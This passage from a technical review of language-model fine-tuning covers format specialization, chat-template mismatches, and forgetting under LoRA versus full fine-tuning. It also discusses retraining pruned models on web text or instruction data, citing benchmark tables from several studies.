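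The order of the two stages is essential. Training the soft prompt and the model together left the TriviaQA score below 1%, as did adding a solved example in ordinary words to every training input. When the first stage used LoRA instead of a soft prompt, TriviaQA accuracy after translation training was about 5%, compared with 13.6% for the soft prompt.

ProMoT reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Translation scores still fell after training on RTE, and summaries got worse after training on French. On PaLM 8B, another Google model, translation training lowered the average on the eight tasks from 26.1 to 22.4 with ProMoT and to 17.8 with standard fine-tuning. A soft prompt is not guaranteed to learn all of the output format, or only the format. Wang and colleagues also tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

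### Narrow training that did not take over

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found nearly the opposite. They trained two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, on one narrow task at a time and then tested them on the general requests in AlpacaEval. A language model compared each answer with one from the same base model trained on LIMA, the small set of varied instruction data. A win rate of 50% means the two were judged equally good.

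| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python snippets | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When asked how US states got their names, the model trained on poems replied in ordinary prose that most names come from geographical features or early settlers. The model trained on recipes gave a list with hyphens, like a list of ingredients, that began with a stray name and Twitter address. Models trained on mathematics often ended unrelated answers with four hash signs and a number, the format for final results in their training data. The closer a request was to a mathematics problem, the more the whole answer looked like the training data. Only the chess-trained model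 behaved like mT5, answering almost every request with a chess game.

Hewitt and colleagues attribute this to abilities base models already have. Before instruction tuning, Llama-2-7B assigned a higher probability to the right answer to a request than to an answer to some other request 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% afterward. Training the base model on LIMA's answers with the requests deleted gave it a win rate of 43.3%. The win rate was still 41.8% when they replaced "user" and "assistant" in the chat template with "A" and "B", so those words were not responsible for the result.

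Applying three handwritten rules to the base model's probabilities gave a win rate of 24.4% without any training. The rules made the end marker more likely as the answer grew longer, raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 tokens, and discouraged repetition. Without the rule about the end marker, the win rate was 10.4%. Learning the form of an answer can therefore help a model use a general ability as well as prevent it from doing so.

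### Why the two results differ

The variety of the training answers is probably important. An RTE answer is one of two words, while poems, recipes and solutions to mathematics problems are longer and differ from one another. Chess games are long too, but they nearly all begin with one of a few moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that these predictable openings partly explain the chess model's behavior, since a model that starts with a chess move will naturally continue the game.

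Results from Wang and colleagues support the same conclusion. With one solved example in the prompt, mT5 scored 17.6% on TriviaQA before fine-tuning, nearly zero after training on either RTE or French translation alone, and 15.8% after training on a mixture of the two. Training on two kinds of answer was enough to preserve short factual replies, but performance on German translation and summarization still collapsed.

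The choice of model also seems to matter. In pretraining, mT5 learned to fill gaps in text, whereas PaLM, Llama 2 and OLMo learned to continue it. After French training, PaLM 8B kept most of its question-answering ability, with its TriviaQA score falling from 44.7% to 37.1%, but its German translation score fell from 23.9 to 3.8. The training settings for PaLM and mT5 also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

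The number of steps doesn't explain the difference. Hewitt and colleagues trained for 5 to 20 passes in batches of 64, or roughly 30 to 320 steps, and mT5 had collapsed by step 300. The size of the steps may have differed, but the two groups used different optimizers, so their learning rates can't be compared directly.

The groups also selected and graded their models differently. For each dataset, Hewitt and colleagues chose the number of training passes that gave the best answers to a separate set of general requests, which favors models that stay general. Wang and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best score on the trained task. Their exact-match tests also mark answers wrong for small formatting errors, such as a stray number at the end, that a judge comparing two answers may overlook. With a win rate of only 23%, the narrowly trained models were usable but clearly worse than models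 trained on varied instructions.

### Visible markers and answers that do not end

In everyday use, formatting errors are usually less complete than mT5's. Some come from training and others from the software that runs the model.

One common error is for template markers to appear in the text shown to the user. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on a template called Harmony, which marks off messages, reasoning and tool calls, and warns that the models will not work correctly without it. A user of the agent toolkit LangChain reports this error in the forum post *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*. The model handled requests that needed a couple of tool calls, but when a request needed about five or more, it sometimes wrote a tool call in raw Harmony markup, which the software treated as the final answer. Either the model or the hosting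 software could be at fault.

A model may also fail to stop after answering. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) examines a base model that answered reasoning problems correctly and then kept writing. In about 60% of these cases, the extra text began with the marker for a new web document. The developers had placed end markers between documents during continued pretraining but masked them from the loss, so the model did not learn to produce them. The paper calls this a plausible cause of the model's lower score under strict grading.

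The same symptom can have a different cause. Soon after Meta released Llama 3, the user Techinix reported in *Not stopping after first generation* that the instruction-tuned model gave an answer in the requested format and then kept going. It apologized for a mistake nobody had pointed out, thanked the user for a correction, and opened one assistant turn after another to say it was still waiting. The base model did not do this. Another user's report, *tokenizer_config.json and config.json specify wrong EOS token*, traces similar behavior to a settings file that specified the end-of-text marker instead of the end-of-turn marker. The model had learned to end its turn properly, but the software did not recognize the marker it used. Correcting the file solved the problem without any training.

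### A different template in training and in use

A model can fail to use a skill it has learned when the prompt template differs slightly from the one used in training. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model on vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. On a benchmark of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while vLLM produced 218, mainly because vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text. Another fault put a stray piece of code into earlier turns. After the template was fixed, valid calls rose to about 1,000, with no change to the model's weights.

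Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, measured the effect of a mismatch between training and test formats in a controlled experiment. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on instruction data in a chat template and tested it with and without the template. Without it, accuracy on the mathematics test GSM8K fell from 39.4% to 23.9%, and the score on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, fell from 30.9% to 16.5%. Both of these lower scores were slightly below the base model's. But accuracy on the programming test HumanEval rose from 16.5% to 30.5% without the template. HumanEval prompts contain the opening lines of a program, which a model can simply continue.

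The markers are not necessary. When Yun and colleagues left them out of both training and testing, the model scored 43.6% on GSM8K and 31.4% on IFEval. They conclude that consistency matters more than the choice of format. But the model scored highest on both tests, with 43.9% and 53.4%, when prompts used templates drawn at random from a pool, which fits that conclusion poorly.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models became much worse at following instructions after further training on plain sentences without their chat template.

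A model's native template is not always the best choice for a benchmark. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that using the native template lowered accuracy on a sample of 200 mathematics questions for all six models tested. That would be expected of a base model, which has not learned to answer in a template. *CaLLM* (2026) compared Gemma 3's native template with the older Alpaca template on two collections of tasks. On one collection, the score was 0.21 with the native template and 0.31 with the Alpaca template, and the gap was largest on tasks that require structured output, such as code. On the other, the averages were almost equal, but the native template did better on some kinds of task and worse on others. A low score under a single template is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a skill.

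### Less variety in open-ended answers

A chat template can also make a model's output less varied when many answers would be acceptable. Yun and colleagues asked a model 1,024 times for a random news item. The headlines were overwhelmingly about science when the request used the chat template, but also covered sports, health and politics when it didn't.

The researchers repeated the comparison with five instruction-tuned models and nine tasks, including stories, explanations and travel suggestions. The bare request gave more varied output in 41 of the 45 combinations. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average distance in meaning between completions of the same short story rose from 0.19 to 0.38. More random sampling did not close the gap, and explicitly asking for creativity usually closed only part of it.

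Answers written without the template were more varied but lower in quality. In a test on AlpacaEval requests, where a separate model picked the best of up to 32 answers, they won less often than answers written with the template. A model trained and tested without any markers won more often than either. Its answers to factual questions were also much more varied than those of the model with the template, but its short story completions were only slightly more varied.

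## Llama 2 trained on code and mathematics as raw text and as questions with answers

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2024) compared training the base model Llama-2-7B on instruction data with training it on ordinary text about the same subject, for both programming and mathematics. Experiments that change only the loss weights or the answer format cannot make this comparison. With full fine-tuning, instruction data caused more forgetting than pretraining text in both subjects, with far fewer tokens. But the model also learned much more of the target skill from instruction data, and most of the forgetting happened after nearly all of that learning was complete.

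### Four datasets and three tests of general ability

| Dataset | Subject | Kind of data | Size in tokens | Longest run in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-Python | Code | Pretraining text: Python files from GitHub | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| OpenWebMath | Mathematics | Pretraining text: web pages | 14.7 billion | 20 billion |
| Magicoder-Evol-Instruct-110K | Code | Instruction data | 73 million | 1.2 billion (16 passes) |
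| MetaMathQA | Mathematics | Instruction data: 395,000 pairs | 103 million | 1.6 billion (16 passes) |

Language models produced much of the instruction data. For Magicoder, GPT-4 repeatedly rewrote existing programming questions to make them harder. For MetaMathQA, GPT-3.5 reworded problems from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and wrote new solutions. Some of the problems give the original answer and ask for a number from the original question.

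Biderman and colleagues trained separate models for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 passes over the instruction data, and on eight amounts of pretraining text from 0.25 to 20 billion tokens. They measured learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems where the model's program must pass a series of tests, and with GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. The GSM8K prompts included five solved examples, which showed even a model trained on web pages what kind of answer to give.

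The measure of forgetting was average accuracy on three other benchmarks. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In WinoGrande, it picks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. WinoGrande has two choices per question and the others usually have four, so random guessing would average about 0.33.

The paper's tables don't include an average score for Llama 2 before this training. It was probably about 0.64, since the models that changed least, those trained with LoRA on 0.25 billion tokens of pretraining text, scored between 0.638 and 0.646.

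### What full fine-tuning cost

The average fell to 0.545 after 20 billion tokens of Python files. It fell to 0.414 after 16 passes over Magicoder, leaving about a quarter of the original model's margin over guessing. The losses were smaller with mathematics. With OpenWebMath, the average reached a low of 0.613 at 16 billion tokens and was 0.618 at 20 billion. Sixteen passes over MetaMathQA lowered the average to 0.559.

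The next table sets these averages beside the scores for the skill being taught.

| Training data | Amount | Target benchmark | Target score | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, pretraining text | 0.25 billion tokens | HumanEval | 0.152 | 0.625 |
| | 4 billion | | 0.218 | 0.599 |
| | 20 billion | | 0.263 | 0.545 |
| Code, instruction data | 2 passes | HumanEval | 0.464 | 0.579 |
| | 4 passes | | 0.470 | 0.512 |
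| | 8 passes | | 0.497 | 0.446 |
| Mathematics, pretraining text | 4 billion tokens | GSM8K | 0.224 | 0.629 |
| | 16 billion | | 0.283 | 0.613 |
| | 20 billion | | 0.293 | 0.618 |
| Mathematics, instruction data | 1 pass | GSM8K | 0.604 | 0.598 |
| | 4 passes | | 0.642 | 0.590 |
| | 16 passes | | 0.599 | 0.559 |

Instruction data lowered the average score far more per token than raw text did. One pass over Magicoder, or 73 million tokens, lowered it to 0.595. It took about 4 billion tokens of Python files, some 55 times as many, to lower it to a similar level. In mathematics, one pass over MetaMathQA lowered the average more than any amount of OpenWebMath tested.

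### Forgetting for each point learned

Biderman and colleagues also plotted the general average against the target score for each dataset, and these trade-off curves lead to a different conclusion from the totals. Two passes over the code instruction data left the model better at both programming and the general benchmarks than 20 billion tokens of Python files did. If the general average started at roughly 0.64 and HumanEval at roughly 0.14, the model lost about 0.2 points of general accuracy for each point it gained on HumanEval with instruction data, and about 0.8 with Python files.

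The gap was narrower in mathematics, where the model scored 0.145 on GSM8K before further training. It lost about 0.09 points for each point gained with one pass over MetaMathQA, and about 0.15 with 20 billion tokens of OpenWebMath. These ratios are rough, especially the one for OpenWebMath, which is based on a loss of only about 0.02 points.

So instruction data did not cause more forgetting for each point gained on the target task, at least early in training. The trade-off became much worse later. Between the second and eighth passes over Magicoder, the HumanEval score rose by 0.033 while the general average fell by 0.133. Between the fourth and sixteenth passes over MetaMathQA, both the target score and the general average fell. A developer who stopped training at the best target score would avoid the lowest general averages, although for code the average had already fallen to 0.446 by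 then.

However, counting by points learned favors the instruction data, because MetaMathQA consists of variations on GSM8K's own training problems. A page from OpenWebMath might instead be a forum discussion about the probability of a poker hand, and a model could learn a good deal from such pages about mathematics that GSM8K does not test. Biderman and colleagues expected instruction data to produce larger gains because its problems are closer to the test problems.

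Another possible explanation is that instruction data moves the model further from its starting point. Biderman and colleagues note that a model that changes less will trivially forget less, but they analyzed the change in the weights only for the runs on Python files, so their results do not show which kind of data changed the weights more. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) gives some support to a general link between change and forgetting. Across 191 comparisons, covering several models, learning rates and LoRA ranks, models that gained more correct answers from new text also lost more of their old ones. The correlation was 0.68, which accounts for a little under half of the variation, so the data itself could still matter.

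### Other differences between the datasets

Besides their question-and-answer format, the instruction datasets differ from the pretraining text most obviously in repetition. The model saw each Magicoder example up to 16 times, whereas the StarCoder runs used new text throughout. Repetition probably explains much of the later decline, but the gap was already there after one pass through Magicoder. The evidence from MetaMathQA is less clear because many of its examples are variants of the same problem, so even one pass involves some repetition.

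The source of the text is harder to rule out as an explanation, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote or rewrote much of the instruction data, while people wrote most of the web pages and probably most of the Python files. A model trained on the instruction data therefore learns patterns in those models' writing as well as the form of an answer. No run used human-written instruction data or model-written web text on the same subject.

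Biderman and colleagues tuned the learning rate to maximize learning and did not keep it the same across the four datasets. The best rate for learning can also cause more forgetting. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, retrained Llama-2-7B on MetaMathQA at several rates and found that a lower rate reduces both learning and forgetting. At the lower rate, full fine-tuning produced more learning and less forgetting than LoRA. Some of the difference between the two kinds of data could therefore come from the learning rates.

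The amount of ordinary English helps explain why code and mathematics differ. Language-detection software classed 99.7% of OpenWebMath as English, and its pages contain many full sentences, while StarCoder-Python is mostly code. Biderman and colleagues give this as the likely reason OpenWebMath caused so little forgetting. The amount of English does not explain the difference between pretraining text and instruction data. Magicoder's questions and explanations contain more English than a typical Python file, yet Magicoder caused more forgetting. MetaMathQA is also in English, but it lacks variety because nearly everything in it is a mathematics problem with a worked solution.

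Evaluators normally score the three general benchmarks by the probability a model assigns to each answer choice, so badly formed replies, the simplest form of format specialization, cannot explain Llama 2's fall to 0.414. The model more often assigned a higher probability to a wrong choice than to the correct one.

A change of style could still contribute to the lower averages. HellaSwag's choices are pieces of everyday narrative, and a model trained for 16 passes on programming answers may judge such prose less well without having lost its knowledge of everyday life. Retraining the model briefly on general text, as Zheng and colleagues did with questions about invented people, would help to distinguish a change of style from lost knowledge. Biderman and colleagues did not try this, so the lower averages do not prove that the knowledge is gone.

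### A broader mixture of instructions

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that narrow content matters more than the question-and-answer form. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the Tülu V2 mixture, which covers many kinds of request. With full fine-tuning, the general average was 0.660 after two passes and 0.652 after four, both slightly above the estimate for the untrained model. It fell to 0.621 only after six.

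After two passes, the model's MT-Bench score had risen from 2.74 to 5.83 out of ten, and its GSM8K score from 0.145 to 0.324. The GSM8K gain is much smaller than the gain from training on MetaMathQA, as expected for a dataset only partly about mathematics.

This is the paper's best evidence against the idea that instruction data in itself causes the damage, because the base model and the three benchmarks are the same and the examples are still requests with answers. The low learning rate for full fine-tuning, 0.000005, may also have limited the damage.

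### What LoRA changed

Biderman and colleagues mainly studied whether LoRA can replace full fine-tuning, and their comparison of data was a by-product. They trained LoRA models of rank 16, 64 and 256 on each of the four datasets. The table gives results after 20 billion tokens of pretraining text or four passes over the instruction data.

| Training data | Measure | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full |
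|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, pretraining text | HumanEval | 0.162 | 0.196 | 0.224 | 0.263 |
| | General average | 0.635 | 0.626 | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| Code, instruction data | HumanEval | 0.358 | 0.417 | 0.498 | 0.470 |
| | General average | 0.652 | 0.632 | 0.631 | 0.512 |
| Mathematics, pretraining text | GSM8K | 0.158 | 0.163 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| | General average | 0.637 | 0.627 | 0.616 | 0.618 |
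| Mathematics, instruction data | GSM8K | 0.580 | 0.624 | 0.625 | 0.642 |
| | General average | 0.616 | 0.608 | 0.599 | 0.590 |

LoRA protected the general average most in code, though in most runs it did so partly by learning less. The exception was rank 256 on Magicoder, which matched full fine-tuning's best HumanEval score after four passes and kept nearly all of the general average. In mathematics the benefit was small. On OpenWebMath, rank 256 forgot as much as full fine-tuning and learned less.

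In code, LoRA models of every rank scored higher on the general benchmarks after four passes over instruction data than after 20 billion tokens of Python files, while full fine-tuning gave the opposite order. After 16 passes, the LoRA models trained on instruction data scored lower than those trained on Python files, at 0.609 for rank 16 and about 0.51 for the two higher ranks. In mathematics, instruction data caused more forgetting than raw text at every rank, even after four passes. How much instruction data harms general ability compared with raw text therefore depends on the training method and the number of passes, as well as on the data.

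LoRA can only make low-rank changes to each weight matrix, which is one reason it usually changes a model less. Biderman and colleagues estimated the rank needed to capture 90% of the variation in the weight changes made by full fine-tuning on Python files. After only 0.25 billion tokens, this rank was already 10 to 100 times higher than the ranks people usually give LoRA, and it grew with further training. This shows that full fine-tuning tends to find high-rank changes, but it doesn't prove that the task needs them.

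Weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, and attention dropout, which randomly disables some of the model's internal connections during training, prevented less forgetting than LoRA. With either method, the model forgot about as much on Magicoder as it did with plain full fine-tuning. LoRA models also gave more varied solutions than fully fine-tuned models, though less varied than the base model, when Biderman and colleagues drew 50 programs for each HumanEval problem. They counted programs as distinct if their text differed at all, so the count is only a rough measure of variety.

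Later studies confirm that LoRA reduces forgetting in many settings but does not prevent it. Du, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Continual Learning Abilities in Language Models*, partly repeated the Magicoder experiment, training Llama-2-7B with LoRA for 32 passes over a fifth of the data. The average on the same three benchmarks fell to 0.584. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, trained the newer Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA on GSM8K and got an average of 60.9%. Adding a penalty for changing the weights that matter most to general ability kept the average at 64.9%, with almost the same mathematics score (24.0% against 24.8%). But they identified those weights using examples from the same three benchmarks, which probably makes the protection look somewhat better than it would be on unrelated tasks.

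*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2025) traces most of LoRA's forgetting to "intruder dimensions", strong new directions in the weight matrices that full fine-tuning does not produce. Sliwa and colleagues note that such directions can increase LoRA's forgetting with some training settings, so a low rank does not guarantee little forgetting. LoRA still does comparatively well among methods that train only a small number of parameters. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six such methods and found that LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings, which included image generation, mathematics and code.

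These benchmarks measure only some of the abilities a model can lose. In O'Neill and colleagues' runs, for example, LoRA did not protect the ability to follow checkable instructions.

### Newer models

The result for pretraining text also holds for newer models, which in some cases forget even less. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on newer text without tuning the learning rate, and their average score on general tasks stayed within 0.005 of its starting value. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports low-to-moderate forgetting from continued pretraining on a subject and moderate forgetting from instruction tuning. Biderman and colleagues found roughly the same order, but a much larger gap.

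Another experiment ranked the two kinds of data in the opposite order. In *Knowledge-Instruct*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a collection of news articles, either as raw text or as requests and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from their facts. Because both sets came from the same articles, their subject matter differed much less than in the Llama 2 experiment. The model averaged 61.9% on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande before training, 65.7% after training on the articles and 67.5% after training on the instruction data. Neither kind of data caused forgetting on these three tests.

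The experiment's design makes it hard to attribute the improvement to either kind of data. Training on the articles disrupted the model's use of its chat template, so Ovadia and colleagues followed it with 10,000 examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. OpenOrca alone raised the original model's average to 65.6%, almost the same as the articles and OpenOrca together. The articles therefore seem to have made little difference to these three scores. They did more harm on GSM8K, where the model scored 65.5% after the articles and OpenOrca, compared with 75.6% after OpenOrca alone and 75.7% after the instruction data made from the articles.

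Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already followed instructions before this training, whereas Llama-2-7B was a base model. Plain articles are a departure from the requests and answers that an instruction-tuned model normally handles. The reversed order is therefore compatible with the Llama 2 results, but it means that those results do not generalize to every starting model.

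## Repairing pruned models with web text or with instructions

Pruning shrinks a trained language model by removing parts of it. The smaller model needs less memory and may run faster, but it predicts text less accurately and answers fewer questions correctly, so developers usually train it again. Because this retraining aims to restore general ability, it is a useful test of pretraining text against instruction data. In one comparison, heavily pruned models recovered far better when retrained on web text than on instructions, but the web runs used more than a thousand times as much data. In experiments with small amounts of each, instructions worked better.

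### Two uses of data

Structured pruning removes whole components, such as layers, while unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero and leaves the model's shape unchanged. Most methods of either kind run a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the model to estimate which parts matter least. Retraining the pruned model also requires data, and some researchers use the same dataset for both steps, which makes it harder to tell whether a difference in results came from calibration or retraining.

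Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Shortened LLaMA*, used different data for each. They removed layers from Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. To choose the layers, they took out each of the 32 in turn, measured the remaining model's perplexity on 10 short passages from books, and deleted those whose absence raised it least. Their smallest version kept 6 layers and 1.5 billion of the original 6.7 billion parameters.

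### Web text and instructions on Vicuna-7B

Kim and colleagues retrained each pruned model in three ways:

- LoRA on 50,000 examples from the instruction dataset Alpaca
- continued pretraining of all the weights on SlimPajama, a collection of web pages, books, code and other text
- continued pretraining on SlimPajama, followed by LoRA on Alpaca

The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 (a set of Wikipedia articles) and average accuracy on seven tests of commonsense reasoning and simple science. Guessing would average about 36%.

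| Parameters left | Share removed | Instructions: perplexity / accuracy | Web text: perplexity / accuracy | Web text, then instructions: perplexity / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 billion | 20% | 18.8 / 60.7% | 14.3 / 61.5% | 14.8 / 63.1% |
| 3.7 billion | 45% | 37.0 / 47.0% | 16.0 / 57.1% | 16.5 / 57.4% |
| 2.7 billion | 60% | 68.9 / 40.1% | 17.1 / 55.0% | 17.8 / 55.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 80% | 1,002.2 / 37.1% | 20.5 / 49.2% | 21.1 / 49.0% |

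The unpruned Vicuna-7B had a perplexity of 17.1 and an accuracy of 65.9%.

When Kim and colleagues pruned models lightly, retraining on web text gave only slightly higher accuracy than retraining on instructions. The gap grew as they removed more layers. At 2.7 billion parameters, the model retrained on instructions had a perplexity of 68.9 and scored little better than guessing, while the one retrained on web text had a perplexity of 17.1 and scored 55.0%. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model retrained on instructions was close to useless.

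These results do not isolate the effect of the kind of data, because the method, the amount of data and the computing power also differed. Continued pretraining updated every weight on 37 to 271 billion tokens, which took 6 to 12 days on eight GPUs. LoRA made two passes over the 50,000 examples on a single GPU, which took about two hours for a lightly pruned 7-billion-parameter model. If an Alpaca example averages 200 tokens, which is probably an overestimate, the two passes total 20 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the shortest web run. A model that has lost 20 of its 32 layers may need far more training than that on any kind of data. Kim and colleagues did not try full fine-tuning on instructions or training on a small sample of web text.

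The scores also depended on which layers were removed. Kim and colleagues tried another selection method, which estimates each layer's effect on the loss and always keeps the first four and last two layers. A model pruned this way to 5.5 billion parameters and retrained on Alpaca alone scored 62.5%, one point above the web-trained model in the table, but its perplexity was much worse, at 21.0 against 14.3.

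### Higher perplexity with higher accuracy

The last two columns of the table allow a cleaner comparison, since both start with the same pruned model and the same training on web text. Adding instructions raised perplexity at every size on both WikiText-2 and the Penn Treebank, a collection of mostly newspaper text. But at the lightest pruning, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 63.1%, with gains on all seven tests. The gains might have come from extra training of any kind, but this is less likely because Kim and colleagues report that the web training at this size had already converged.

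Both changes are possible because perplexity depends on the probability of every token in an article, while the accuracy tests depend only on how the model ranks a few answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a science question an average log-probability of −1.20 per token and a wrong answer −1.15, so it chooses the wrong one. Instruction training might lower these values to −1.22 and −1.30. Both answers are then less probable, but the model chooses the right one.

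The rise in perplexity was also small. Going from 14.3 to 14.8 raises the loss by 0.03 nats per token, so the model gives the actual next token about 3% less probability on average. A slight change in the style of text the model predicts could account for that.

At heavier pruning, average accuracy barely changed, partly because gains and losses canceled out. HellaSwag scores rose by about a point at every size, while scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, fell slightly at the three smaller sizes. Instructions may mainly help a model use knowledge it already has, so a heavily pruned model would gain less from them, but the experiment does not test this.

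Perplexity and accuracy diverge more in the unpruned models. LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 12.6 on WikiText-2, compared with 17.1 for Vicuna-7B, its chat-tuned version, but their accuracies were almost the same, at 66.3% and 65.9%. After retraining on web text, the 2.7-billion-parameter model also had a perplexity of 17.1, but its accuracy was 10.9 points lower than Vicuna's. Web text had made the small model good at predicting encyclopedia prose, while chat training had made Vicuna worse at it. Equal perplexity is therefore weak evidence that two models with different training histories are equally capable.

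Perplexity measured right after pruning can also be misleading. *Small LLMs* (2026) describes a model with a perplexity of 36,761.5 on WikiText-2 at that point. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, it was about as good as models pruned to the same size by other methods.

### When a small amount of raw text does worse

In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) got better results with instructions than with Wikipedia text. Their method rotates the signals that pass between a model's layers so that the dimensions that vary most come first, then removes those that vary least, as measured on calibration data. They pruned Llama 2 models using either WikiText-2 or the instruction dataset Alpaca, then retrained each model with LoRA on the same dataset. The table gives average accuracy on five tests, all of which Kim and colleagues also used.

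| Model | Slicing level | WikiText-2, pruned only | WikiText-2, retrained | Alpaca, pruned only | Alpaca, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (unpruned: 69.0%) | 20% | 58.2% | 57.3% | 63.7% | 65.5% |
| | 25% | 55.5% | 56.2% | 60.9% | 63.0% |
| | 30% | 51.5% | 54.2% | 57.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 2 70B (unpruned: 76.6%) | 20% | 72.3% | 72.8% | 74.4% | 75.8% |
| | 30% | 66.1% | 69.0% | 71.7% | 74.3% |

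Alpaca gave the better model in every row, but most of the difference existed before retraining. For the 7B model at 20%, the final gap was 8.2 points, of which 5.5 came from using Alpaca to choose what to cut. Retraining then added 1.8 points with Alpaca and subtracted 0.9 with WikiText-2. At 30%, retraining helped by similar amounts with both datasets, although the model pruned with WikiText-2 had lost more in pruning.

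Ashkboos and colleagues attribute Alpaca's advantage to its similarity to the benchmark tasks. The 7B model's scores at 20% pruning support this. Retraining on WikiText-2 raised the HellaSwag score from 59.0% to 61.1% but lowered the score on a set of easy science questions from 59.8% to 54.3%. Training a model to continue passages should improve its performance on HellaSwag more than its ability to answer questions.

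WikiText-2 also represents pretraining text poorly. It is running text with no requests, as pretraining text is, but every passage comes from Wikipedia, so it has no fiction, forum discussions or code. Alpaca has a fixed format but covers a wide range of everyday tasks, while SlimPajama is raw text with broad content. Ashkboos and colleagues also retrained on less WikiText-2 (about 1,000 sequences, or roughly a million tokens) than Alpaca (about 5,000 sequences). Their result is evidence against retraining on a small, narrow sample of raw text, and it does not conflict with the recovery that Kim and colleagues achieved with billions of tokens of varied text.

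Narrow content is a less convincing explanation for the results of Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Compresso*, because their raw text came from the broad web corpus C4. They chose instructions because they did not have LLaMA's original pretraining data and because instruction data had already proved useful for fine-tuning finished models. Earlier work had also found that pruning with C4 gave reasonable perplexity but poor results on tasks, which Guo and colleagues attribute to differences between C4 and the original data. Their experiment is better evidence than this argument, which is weak by itself because instructions are even less like the original data, as they acknowledge.

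In one study, researchers pruned LLaMA-7B to 5.4 billion parameters with a method that learns what to remove while training the model with LoRA, so they used the same data for both pruning and training. They tried 20,000 texts from C4, 96,000 texts generated by the model itself, and 52,000 instructions with answers from GPT-4.

| Test | Unpruned | C4 | Model's own text | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
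| Commonsense reasoning | 62.2 | 56.4 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 57.7 | 52.8 | 55.2 | 60.4 |
| MMLU | 36.8 | 22.9 | 27.9 | 31.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 32.3 | 28.7 | 29.7 | 31.5 |

The model trained on instructions scored best on all four tests. With C4, the MMLU score fell below the 25% expected from guessing. This comparison is fairer than the one on Vicuna, because the training method was the same and the C4 sample, at about 20 million tokens, was not obviously smaller than the instruction set. But Guo and colleagues put a long prompt before every input, in training and in testing, that told the model about the pruning and asked it to respond to a request. This may have favored instructions, since the prompt fits an instruction better than a web page. Removing the prompt at test time lowered the instruction-trained model's commonsense score by 4 points.

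The model's own text also beat C4, even though it contained no deliberate requests and answers. Part of the reason may be that there was almost five times as much of it. *COMPACT* (2025) compared equal amounts, retraining a pruned Qwen 2.5-0.5B on 900 million tokens of either educational web text or text that the unpruned model had generated. The generated text was incoherent in places but improved scores on every benchmark, whereas the web text did not improve scores on MMLU or the mathematics test GSM8K. Retraining on text similar to what a model already produces therefore seems to help, even when it isn't in question-and-answer form. Very small samples of web text do almost nothing. In *OPTIMA* (2025), retraining on the 128 C4 samples already used for pruning raised average accuracy by at most 0.17 points for Llama 3.2 1B and not at all for the 3B model.

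### Which instructions

The content of the instructions can matter as much as the choice between instructions and raw text. He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *PASER*, developed a method for selecting them:

1. It groups instructions by meaning, on the assumption that each group exercises a different ability.
2. For each group, it measures how far pruning has moved the model's next-token predictions from those of the original model.
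3. It gives the most damaged groups the largest share of the training budget.
4. Within a group, it prefers examples where the predictions changed a lot and the text is short, and it skips examples that seem to conflict with those already chosen.

He and colleagues pruned LLaMA2-7B with LLM-Pruner, which raised its perplexity on WikiText-2 from 12.6 to 20.3 and lowered its score on the seven tests used for Vicuna from 62.9% to 57.8%. Retraining the pruned model on a fifth of Alpaca, selected by PASER, brought perplexity down to 16.4 and the score up to 61.1%. So training on instructions can lower a damaged model's perplexity on ordinary text. It raised Vicuna's perplexity slightly, but only after training on web text had repaired most of the damage.

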